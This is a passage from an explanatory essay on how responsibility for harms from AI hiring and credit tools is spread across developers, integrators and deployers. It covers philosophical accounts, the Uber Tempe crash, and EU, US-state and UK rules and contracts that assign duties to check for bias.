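Parfit was writing about which acts are right or wrong. The philosopher Michael Zimmerman, whom Kiener quotes, makes the same point about responsibility. He says it "is not to be cut up, like a pie", so a person can be fully responsible even when others are too.

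Feeling less responsible doesn't make anyone less responsible. In the balloon experiment by Beyer and colleagues, the co-player's presence changed how much control participants felt they had, but not what they had done. A compliance manager who feels only a third responsible because two other firms are involved may likewise be underestimating their responsibility.

Compensation, however, must be divided, because an applicant should not collect three times for the same loss. A court can order three firms to pay a third each without concluding that each committed a third of the wrong.

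What other people do can reduce a person's responsibility if it changes what she ought to have done. The retailer has a good reason to check less if the software company shows it recent tests in which older and younger applicants scored alike, but not if it only assumes that such tests exist. Whether the retailer has such a reason depends on the quality of the evidence, regardless of how many firms are involved.

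Philosophers also disagree about whether a smaller causal contribution means less responsibility. Sara Bernstein argues that responsibility is proportionate to a person's causal contribution, but Kiener notes that the size of a contribution depends on what causation is. If causing something means supplying the force behind it, each company contributed more to Joan's rejection than to Ruth's, because either penalty alone was enough to reject Joan. If it means making a difference, each contributed more to Ruth's, because removing either penalty would have let her pass. So even people who accept degrees of responsibility can't work them out by counting the contributors.

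### When nobody answers, or the wrong person does

A rejected applicant may get no answer from anyone even though several people are responsible. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to holding people accountable for harms involving computers. She and three co-authors applied them to machine learning in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*. The table shows how each might appear in the hiring example.

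| Barrier | In the hiring chain |
| --- | --- |
| Many hands | Nobody can easily tell whether the model, the instructions or the cut-off led to a rejection |
| Bugs | The software company calls the age gap an unavoidable error |
| The computer as scapegoat | The recruiter tells the applicant that "the system" rejected her |
| Ownership without liability | The software company earns the licence fees, while its terms leave customers with the losses |

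The excuse that bugs are inevitable has become more plausible since 1996, because some error is normal in a statistical system. Nissenbaum and her co-authors imagine a skin cancer detector with an expected accuracy of 94%. Its developers can describe any wrong diagnosis as one of the errors they expected. But an expected overall error rate does not excuse errors concentrated in one group. Suppose a hiring tool judges 94% of 1,000 applicants correctly. If 100 of the applicants are older, and 40 of the 60 errors affect them, the tool is wrong about 40% of older applicants and about 2% of the rest.

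Nissenbaum compares blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting. The bullet helped cause the death, but it had no intentions. The barriers to accountability she describes make it easier for the people behind the computer to avoid answering for harm, but none of them makes those people less blameworthy.

Sometimes the human operator nearest to an accident takes the blame for a system she had little control over. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for such cases. A car's crumple zone protects the people inside, but a moral crumple zone, as Singhal (2026) explains in *The Conscience Fallacy*, protects the system at the operator's expense.

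In March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. Rafaela Vasquez, who was behind the wheel, was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board named her distraction by her phone as the probable cause.

The board also found serious faults in the car and in Uber's safety culture and supervision of operators. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever the car drove itself. The previous autumn, it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.

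Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber with a crime. In 2020 a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had reached a private settlement with Herzberg's family.

Vasquez bore some of the blame, because watching the road was her job and she could have done it better. The case still fits Elish's idea, because the person nearest to the crash was the only one to face criminal charges. By Thompson's standard, Uber's managers should have expected her attention to lapse, because they had left her alone to watch a car that rarely needed her.

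A recruiter who approves a tool's rejections could be blamed as the person nearest the decision, but outsiders don't always assign blame that way. In the hacking story in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, participants who also judged the AI's developer rated the developer as a major cause and, as a result, attributed less to the user. An applicant who knows which company built the tool may therefore blame the recruiter less.

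Singhal argues that an AI model can itself act as the crumple zone. In his view, saying that a model "went rogue" draws attention away from the people who chose its training data, ranked its answers and set its limits. He bases this on the wording of laws and companies' safety frameworks, and did not measure whom people blame.

### Giving one person the decision

An employer might try to avoid these disputes by ensuring that only one person can ever be responsible for a decision. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, worked out what this requires. Like Jiang and Naumov, they count a person as responsible if she could have guaranteed a different outcome, though here she could have done so at any point in the process. They call responsibility diffused when at least two people meet this condition.

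Suppose a recruiter can invite an applicant to interview or propose a rejection, and a manager must then confirm or overturn each proposed rejection. If the applicant is rejected, both are responsible, because the recruiter could have invited her and the manager could have overturned the proposal. The employer can prevent this shared responsibility by giving one person the whole decision, either by letting the recruiter decide alone or by having the manager decide every case with only advice from the recruiter.

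Naumov and Tao proved that when two people act in turn and each knows what has already happened, diffusion of responsibility is impossible only if one of them can force any outcome from the start. With three or more people, the others may influence who gets to decide, but someone must eventually be able to settle the decision alone. For example, a team leader could assign each application to one of two recruiters, who then decides without her.

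For one party to be solely responsible for a decision, it must have the power to force either result, but that power is not sufficient. The US Congress has this power over a bill, because it can pass the bill by overriding the president's veto or kill it by not passing it. Yet if the president vetoes a bill and Congress fails to override the veto, both are responsible for the bill's failure.

Preventing diffusion by leaving a decision to one person can let more mistakes through. When the manager reviews proposed rejections, two people have a chance to notice a mistake instead of one. In Cymek's blinded inspection experiment, pairs found far more targets than lone inspectors did. If Parfit and Zimmerman are right, there is also less reason to leave the decision to one person, because two people can each be fully responsible for a decision they share.

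The definition leaves out much of what matters morally, including what people intended, how hard they tried and how likely they were to succeed. It also assumes that everyone knows the earlier moves, but a retailer seldom knows what its model supplier did.

Defining responsibility as the ability to guarantee a different outcome also gives odd results for groups. Naumov and Tao mention a majority vote on paper ballots as a way to avoid diffusion without putting one person in charge. But if three managers vote in secret and all reject an applicant, none could have guaranteed her an interview. By this definition none is responsible, although most people would say that all three rejected her, so the vote has avoided diffusion by creating a responsibility gap.

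Changing the order in which people act can sometimes close a responsibility gap. Jiang and Naumov imagine a dance team of one woman and two men, in which the woman must wear the same colour as one of the men. If all three choose in secret, nobody can guarantee a match. If the woman chooses last and knows what the men are wearing, she can always match one of them, so she alone is responsible if the team fails. A retailer that receives the software company's test results before switching on the tool is in a similar position if it can refuse to use it.

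### The duty to look for the next fault

Blame depends on what people did and what they knew or should have known, and disputes about it can take years, as Mobley's case against Workday shows. A duty to check can be given to whoever is able to find a fault and stop it, even if that person had no part in causing it. An employer can therefore decide who will compare applicants' ages next month to check for bias without knowing who caused last year's rejections.

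Thompson recommends that organisations name overseers in advance. These overseers must watch for weaknesses in how the organisation works and correct them or recommend changes. If they neglect this duty, it is clear whom to blame, even when many people contributed to the eventual harm.

The organisation still has to find out what went wrong, and it is useful to know who did what even if nobody wants to punish them. *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (Thompson, 2014) criticises the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 for declining to judge individuals. The commission reported that agencies had not shared information, but not which officials had failed to share it, so reformers could not tell which jobs to redesign.

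Thompson wants overseers to be independent and well informed, and he admits that these aims conflict. Someone on the recruitment team knows how the tool works in practice but may not want to slow her colleagues down. An outsider has no such loyalty but may not know what to check. The retailer might choose a compliance manager from another department and give her the ages of all applicants, including those the tool rejected. Thompson acknowledges that this adds another person to an already long chain, but her job is precisely defined.

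A compliance manager responsible for a retailer's automated screening tool needs to see the applications it rejects, and she needs the time to review them and the authority to suspend the tool. If the retailer appoints her but doesn't let her see the rejected applications, it has mainly decided who will take the blame. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver in Uber's self-driving test car, had a clear duty to watch the road, but Uber had made that duty hard to perform for hours on end.

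## Rules that assign the duty to check

A retailer can make one of its own managers responsible for finding faults in a hiring tool, but it can't give orders to the software company that built the tool. Laws and contracts can assign duties across firms in five main ways, but none of them meets all four conditions for catching a fault.

| Arrangement | Can the party see the fault? | Does it know the check is its job? | Does it gain from finding the fault? | Can it fix it? |
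| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One answerable party | Only if suppliers share information | Yes | Yes, if claims or fines are likely | Its own part |
| Separate duties for each role | Its own part | Yes, for the listed tasks | Only if somebody enforces the duties | Its own part |
| Joint liability, with firms settling up later | No help | No, any of them could check | Yes, but less if the others pay their shares | No help |
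| Mandatory disclosure along the chain | Yes, if the supplier knows of it | No | Slightly, because ignorance is a weaker excuse | No help |
| A named senior person | If she has access | Yes | Yes, personally | If she has the authority |

US lending law and New York City's audit law for hiring tools both rely mainly on holding one party responsible. The New York law shows that this achieves little when employers don't expect to be caught breaking it.

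Under joint liability, a victim can collect her whole loss from any one of the firms responsible, which can then recover contributions from the others. This protects her if one firm goes bankrupt, but it may not lead to more checking. In the earlier example, three firms faced an expected loss of €100,000, and a €30,000 test would have cut it by €70,000. If the firm that pays the victim recovers a third from each of the others, the test is still worth only about €23,300 to each firm, so none buys it. If the software company has no money, the other two must cover its share, and the test is worth €35,000 to each of them.

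How a court divides the loss also affects whether firms test. If it divides the loss only among firms that did not test, and none of the three did, each can expect to pay about €33,300. A firm that tests avoids its entire share, so testing is just worth its €30,000 cost. With four firms, the share falls to €25,000, which is less than testing costs.

### Provider and deployer in the EU

The EU's AI Act of 2024 gives separate duties to developers, which it calls providers, and to deployers. The strictest duties cover "high-risk" uses, including screening job applicants and scoring people's credit, but not the ordinary ranking of social media posts.

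The provider of a CV-screening tool must manage its risks, examine its data for bias, document how it works and design it so that a person can oversee it. The provider must keep monitoring the tool after selling it, and certifies its own compliance without an outside inspector. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, and monitor the tool. If the deployer has reason to think the tool endangers people's rights, it must tell the provider and the authorities and stop using the tool.

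The deployer's monitoring duty depends on the provider's instructions. If the software company tells customers to compare the ages of rejected and interviewed applicants every month, the retailer has a clear legal duty to do so. If the instructions don't mention age, each firm may believe it has done its part. Before using a credit-scoring system, a bank must also assess how it could affect people's fundamental rights, but a private employer generally has no such duty for a hiring tool.

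A deployer can become a provider, with all a provider's duties, in three ways under Article 25:

- **It puts its own name on a high-risk system.** A retailer might sell the screening tool to other shops under its own brand. A contract can assign the duties differently in this case.
- **It substantially modifies a high-risk system.** Retraining the tool on the retailer's past hiring decisions could count, while choosing a cut-off that the tool lets every customer choose probably would not.
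- **It gives another system a high-risk purpose.** A retailer that set up a general chatbot to score CVs would be an example.

The last route could surprise an employer that thinks of itself as only a customer, because it would need to know how the chatbot behaves and where it fails. Perhaps only the chatbot's developer knows this.

Amendments in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) require the original provider to help the new provider. It must supply enough documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. The original provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. For example, a chatbot company that bans hiring uses in its terms does not have to give this help to a retailer that ignores the ban.

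The software company in the hiring chain is in a better position, because it openly builds a high-risk tool on a model bought for that purpose. The two companies must agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the model company will provide. The amendments allow fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of these duties, with lower limits for smaller firms. The agreement gives the software company a way to get information that a large supplier might otherwise refuse to share, though the two still have to negotiate the details.

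The same amendments postponed most of these duties, partly because the technical standards were late.

| Date | What starts to apply |
| --- | --- |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on developers of general-purpose models, including documentation for firms that build on them |
| 2 December 2026 | A ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, postponed from August 2026 |
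| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices |

Tools already on the market on the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly. Tools intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed. If the software company sells its first copy in November 2027, it can keep selling the same version to new customers without meeting the high-risk duties. This would give it a reason to avoid improvements that might count as a significant change.

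The ban on sexual images divides responsibility by what each party controls. A provider breaks it if its system foreseeably and reproducibly produces such images and lacks reasonable safeguards, while a deployer breaks it only by using the system to make them. When X users made such images with Grok, X warned that the users would face consequences. Under the new ban, a company that offers an image generator without safeguards can't escape responsibility by blaming its users.

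Another amendment lets deployers of high-risk systems process sensitive data such as ethnicity when this is strictly necessary to find or correct bias, but it doesn't require them to do so. They may not pass this data to other parties, so a retailer can't send each applicant's ethnicity to the software company for analysis. It could instead calculate each group's selection rate and send only the rates. Age is not in the EU's list of specially protected data, so checking for the age fault needs no such exemption.

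Supervisors can also divide the work. If one corporate group builds both the model and the tool, the European Commission's AI Office generally supervises both. If separate groups build them, the Commission supervises the model and a national authority supervises the tool. If a fault comes from the way the model and the tool interact, the two supervisors would then have to share what they know, as the firms must.

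### Suing for harm in Europe

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product and uses joint liability. A person injured by a defective product can claim the full loss from any liable manufacturer, including the maker of a faulty component, without proving that anyone was careless. Manufacturers can't use contracts to avoid liability to the victim. They can usually recover money from one another afterwards, although a small software company can negotiate a waiver that prevents such claims by the manufacturer that used its component.

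The directive covers death, injury, property damage and the loss of personal data files, so it gives a car maker more reason to test its driving software. Discrimination alone is not enough for a claim, so the retailer and its suppliers have almost no new reason to look for age bias.

The separate AI Liability Directive would have helped a rejected applicant more. It would have let courts order firms to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a firm's fault had caused the system's harmful output. The European Commission proposed the directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

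European job applicants can still use discrimination law, under which an employer must disprove discrimination once the applicant has shown facts that suggest it, but those facts are hard to find. Galina Meister, an engineer, suspected that an employer had rejected her because of her age, sex and ethnic origin. In 2012 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that she had no right to learn whether the employer had hired someone else, but that a court could take into account the employer's refusal to tell her.

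### Colorado's retreat from a duty of care

Colorado's AI law of 2024 would have required both developers and deployers to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. It never took effect. Elon Musk's xAI challenged it, and a federal court blocked its enforcement on 27 April 2026 (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). The governor signed a replacement on 14 May. It covers decisions from 1 January 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*, 2026).

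The replacement law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), does not contain the duty of reasonable care, although Mills describes it as keeping that duty. ArentFox Schiff's law firm commentary *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* confirms that legislators dropped the duty along with annual impact assessments. The remaining requirements mainly concern disclosure.

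Under the act, developers must tell deployers what a tool is for, what kinds of data it was trained on, what its known limitations are and how to monitor it. They must also report any update likely to affect its results. But they have no duty to test for bias, so a developer that has never compared a tool's results for older and younger applicants has no known age bias to disclose.

The act also gives component suppliers a reason not to ask how their components are used. A supplier that doesn't actually know its component has gone into a decision tool is not a developer under the act and has no duty to give anyone information. The model company might therefore prefer not to find out which of its customers build hiring software.

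Deployers must tell people that they use such a tool and, within 30 days of a rejection, explain what part it played. A rejected applicant can ask for a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have training, the authority to overturn the decision and enough information to understand the tool's result, and must not simply accept it. This requires much more than the rubber-stamping that the ICO suspected was common in the UK. But someone who reviews one rejected application at a time can still miss a pattern across thousands of rejections.

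Only the attorney general can enforce these disclosure duties. Penalties can reach $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff. Until 2030, however, a firm will usually have 60 days to correct a first violation without a penalty, if it can be corrected. Legislators gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the fiscal year in which the duties begin, assuming that enforcement would take two fifths of one employee's time. At that staffing level, the risk of an investigation gives most firms little reason to check.

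Applicants can still sue for discrimination under older Colorado law, and the new act sets out how developers and deployers share liability in those suits. Each can be liable in proportion to its fault, but a developer is liable only if the deployer used the tool as the developer intended, advertised or agreed. The act doesn't create joint liability beyond what existing law allows, so if the developer is bankrupt, the applicant may lose the part of the compensation that the developer owed.

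### Connecticut, California and the federal order

Connecticut's governor signed an AI law on 27 May 2026, according to Proskauer's *Connecticut Enacts New AI Law* (2026). Its rules on automated decisions concern employment. From October 2027, employers must tell applicants before a decision that they use an automated tool, what data it analyses and how it assesses that data. Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), the developer must give the employer the information the employer needs for these notices. Either the developer or the employer may withhold trade secrets if they explain why.

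A developer and an employer can transfer the notice duties to the developer by contract, but the contract must state clearly which duties the developer takes on. This requirement avoids the vague clauses that the ICO found in British hiring contracts. The transfer could work well for a software company with hundreds of customers, which could write one accurate notice for all of them. As in Colorado, however, these duties concern information, and the act does not require either firm to test the tool.

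Since October 2026, employers in Connecticut can't cite their use of an automated tool as a defense against a discrimination complaint. Mills calls this the strictest employer liability rule in any state. It may change less than this description suggests, because employers elsewhere are generally responsible for discriminatory selection methods too, and Colorado's new act also rules out this defense. Connecticut courts can also consider an employer's tests for bias, including their quality, how recent they were, their results and the employer's response. This may be the more useful change, since a careful employer can benefit from testing even if applicants later sue.

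But another rule in the same Connecticut discrimination statute makes it harder to run the most obvious test, comparing the ages of rejected and interviewed applicants. Employers generally may not ask for an applicant's age, date of birth or graduation date on an initial application, so the retailer would first have to estimate ages from CVs. The rule protects older applicants from a recruiter who would hold their age against them, but not from a language model that can infer it from a long career.

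California took a similar approach in October 2025, through employment rules from its Civil Rights Council. Under the rules, a company that performs a traditional employer function for an employer, such as screening applicants, is the employer's agent, even if software does the screening. Employers must keep data from automated decision systems for four years. As in Connecticut, tests for bias can count as evidence. An employer that wants to rely on its tests in court will usually have to give up legal privilege over them, so employers whose lawyers keep all the results confidential benefit less from testing.

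The federal government has moved in the opposite direction. Executive Order 14281 of April 2025 directed federal agencies to give less priority to enforcing rules against disparate impact, Mills reports. This makes federal investigations less likely, but a president can't repeal an act of Congress by executive order, so job applicants can still bring disparate impact claims themselves, as Mobley has done against Workday. This leaves more of the enforcement to private plaintiffs, who often can't get the data they need, and to states with small enforcement budgets.

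### Contracts that shift the loss

Firms can use contracts to undo much of the way a law assigns responsibility between them. In an indemnity, one firm promises to cover another's losses from certain claims. A liability cap limits how much one firm can owe the other.

OpenAI's consumer terms of December 2024 required business users to indemnify OpenAI against third-party claims arising from their use of its services. The terms limited OpenAI's own liability to $100 or the customer's payments over the previous 12 months, whichever was greater. They also barred customers from using output about a person to make employment or credit decisions about that person. A software company building a hiring tool would sign separate business terms, but these also based the liability cap on 12 months' fees.

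A cap on liability can greatly reduce the incentive to test. Suppose the retailer pays the software company €40,000 a year, and their contract makes the software company responsible for faults but caps its liability at a year's fees. The €30,000 test reduces the chance of a €1,000,000 loss by seven percentage points, so it would be worth €70,000 to the software company without the cap but is worth only €2,800 with it. If applicants could sue the software company directly, their claims would restore some of the incentive, unless the retailer had promised to indemnify it against those too.

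Colorado's new act voids indemnity clauses that would protect a developer or deployer from paying for its own discriminatory acts. Holland & Knight (2026) therefore advises firms to review their AI contracts immediately. The ban doesn't protect a deployer that used a tool in a way its developer never intended, if the developer made the required disclosures. Firms can still buy insurance, and the act doesn't affect most other commercial terms, so a cap on claims between a developer and a deployer may still be valid if it doesn't amount to an indemnity.

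Most customers find it difficult to negotiate better terms. Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, agrees with Cobbe and colleagues that large providers impose standard terms that disclaim responsibility. It adds that separate negotiations between every pair of firms may be impractical when supply chains keep changing. A legal ban on certain clauses avoids this problem because it applies to every contract. Suppliers might respond by raising prices, but bearing the losses would still give them more reason to test.

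### Naming a senior person

The UK has tried to reduce diffusion of responsibility inside financial firms by assigning responsibilities to named managers. After the 2008 crisis, a parliamentary commission found that senior bankers had escaped responsibility by claiming ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. Since 2016, the Senior Managers Regime has required banks to give regulators a written statement of what each senior manager is responsible for. If the bank breaks a rule in that manager's area, regulators can penalise the manager for not taking reasonable steps to prevent it.

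One case under this regime involved reliance on a supplier. In April 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system run by SABIS, a technology company owned by TSB's parent group. The move failed, and many customers lost access to their accounts. Regulators fined TSB £48.65 million in 2022. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620. It found that he had not done enough to make sure SABIS was ready and able to manage its own subcontractors.

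Abarca could not use the supplier's statement that it was ready as an excuse. A comparable rule for hiring would require the retailer's head of recruitment to show what she did to check the software company's assurances. But the regime was already in force when TSB's system failed, so naming a responsible person did not prevent the failure. The case shows that regulators can identify someone to penalise in a chain of suppliers, which helps with the problem of many hands, but it is weaker evidence that the regime reduces diffusion of responsibility.

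Most of the evidence on behaviour comes from firms' reports about themselves. In a 2020 evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority, about 95% of the firms surveyed thought the regime had improved individual behaviour. Firms might be reluctant to tell their regulator that its policy had failed, and other reforms after the crisis could also have improved behaviour. A better test would compare how often similar firms inside and outside the regime discovered faults before customers did.

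There are reasons to expect some effect, however. In the control-room experiments, people checked more when they expected individual feedback, and a regulator that can ask a manager to account for her steps creates a similar expectation. The threat of a personal sanction is also harder to spread across many people than a company's fine. But it works only if the manager could have known about the fault and prevented it. In a 2026 review quoted by Reed and colleagues, the UK's financial regulator warned that delegating work to AI agents could make it harder to identify a responsible person or for that person to exercise "meaningful human control". A manager who can't see what an agent's suppliers did may become a moral crumple zone, blamed for failures she had little control over.

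### Matching duties to what each party knows

The software industry prefers to give each firm duties that fit its role. BSA argues that developers know how they built a model, deployers know how it is used, and integrators, which build other firms' models into products, know what they changed. Developers don't know how customers use the model, deployers don't know how it was trained, and integrators often know little about either. BSA says that requiring a firm to control what it can't see would be unworkable, and would leave the firm best placed to act without a duty. It compares role-based duties with privacy laws, which distinguish between firms that decide how to use personal data and firms that process it for them.

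BSA represents software companies, which benefit if their customers are responsible for everything that happens after a sale. Even so, its argument is sound for checks that only one firm can make. Only the retailer can compare all its rejected and interviewed applicants, so asking the model company to do it would achieve nothing. The argument is weaker where it assumes that what firms know is fixed. A software company that says it knows nothing about its customers' results could ask for them, but it has no reason to ask if the law excuses its ignorance.

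In *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, written for the Ada Lovelace Institute, Brown (2023) proposed requiring information to flow both ways between suppliers and deployers. Deployers often need information from suppliers to meet their own legal duties, and they need a way to report problems to the supplier that can fix them. Brown also warned that a small business selling directly to customers may lack the power or access to deal with every risk. Reed and colleagues would keep the firm using the AI mainly responsible, but would also give suppliers duties based on their contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm.

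One objection to giving more firms a duty to check is that each may rely on the others. The volunteer's dilemma predicts this when any one of several firms could do the same job, and physicians told that they shared responsibility equally with an AI's developers became overconfident. A law that required the model company, the software company and the retailer all to "prevent bias" would, in theory, create the same situation.

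This objection is much weaker when the duties differ. If only the retailer must compare applicants' ages and only the software company must test made-up CVs, neither can rely on the other to do its check, and either would clearly be at fault for skipping it. Deliberate overlap can still be worthwhile for serious faults, particularly if the second check is blinded or uses different data. But the law should then say who does each check instead of giving everyone the same general duty.

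When each firm has to check only its own component, the firms can miss a fault that the components cause together. The age fault comes from a small bias in the model, a preference in the instructions and the retailer's cut-off, so each of the three firms could pass a test of its own part. Someone must also have the duty to check the result of the whole chain. In hiring, the retailer is the natural choice because it has the data, but its supplier would need a duty to act on what the retailer finds. A workable rule might require the retailer to report selection rates by age every month, and give the software company 30 days to investigate any large gap and repair the tool or explain why the gap is justified.
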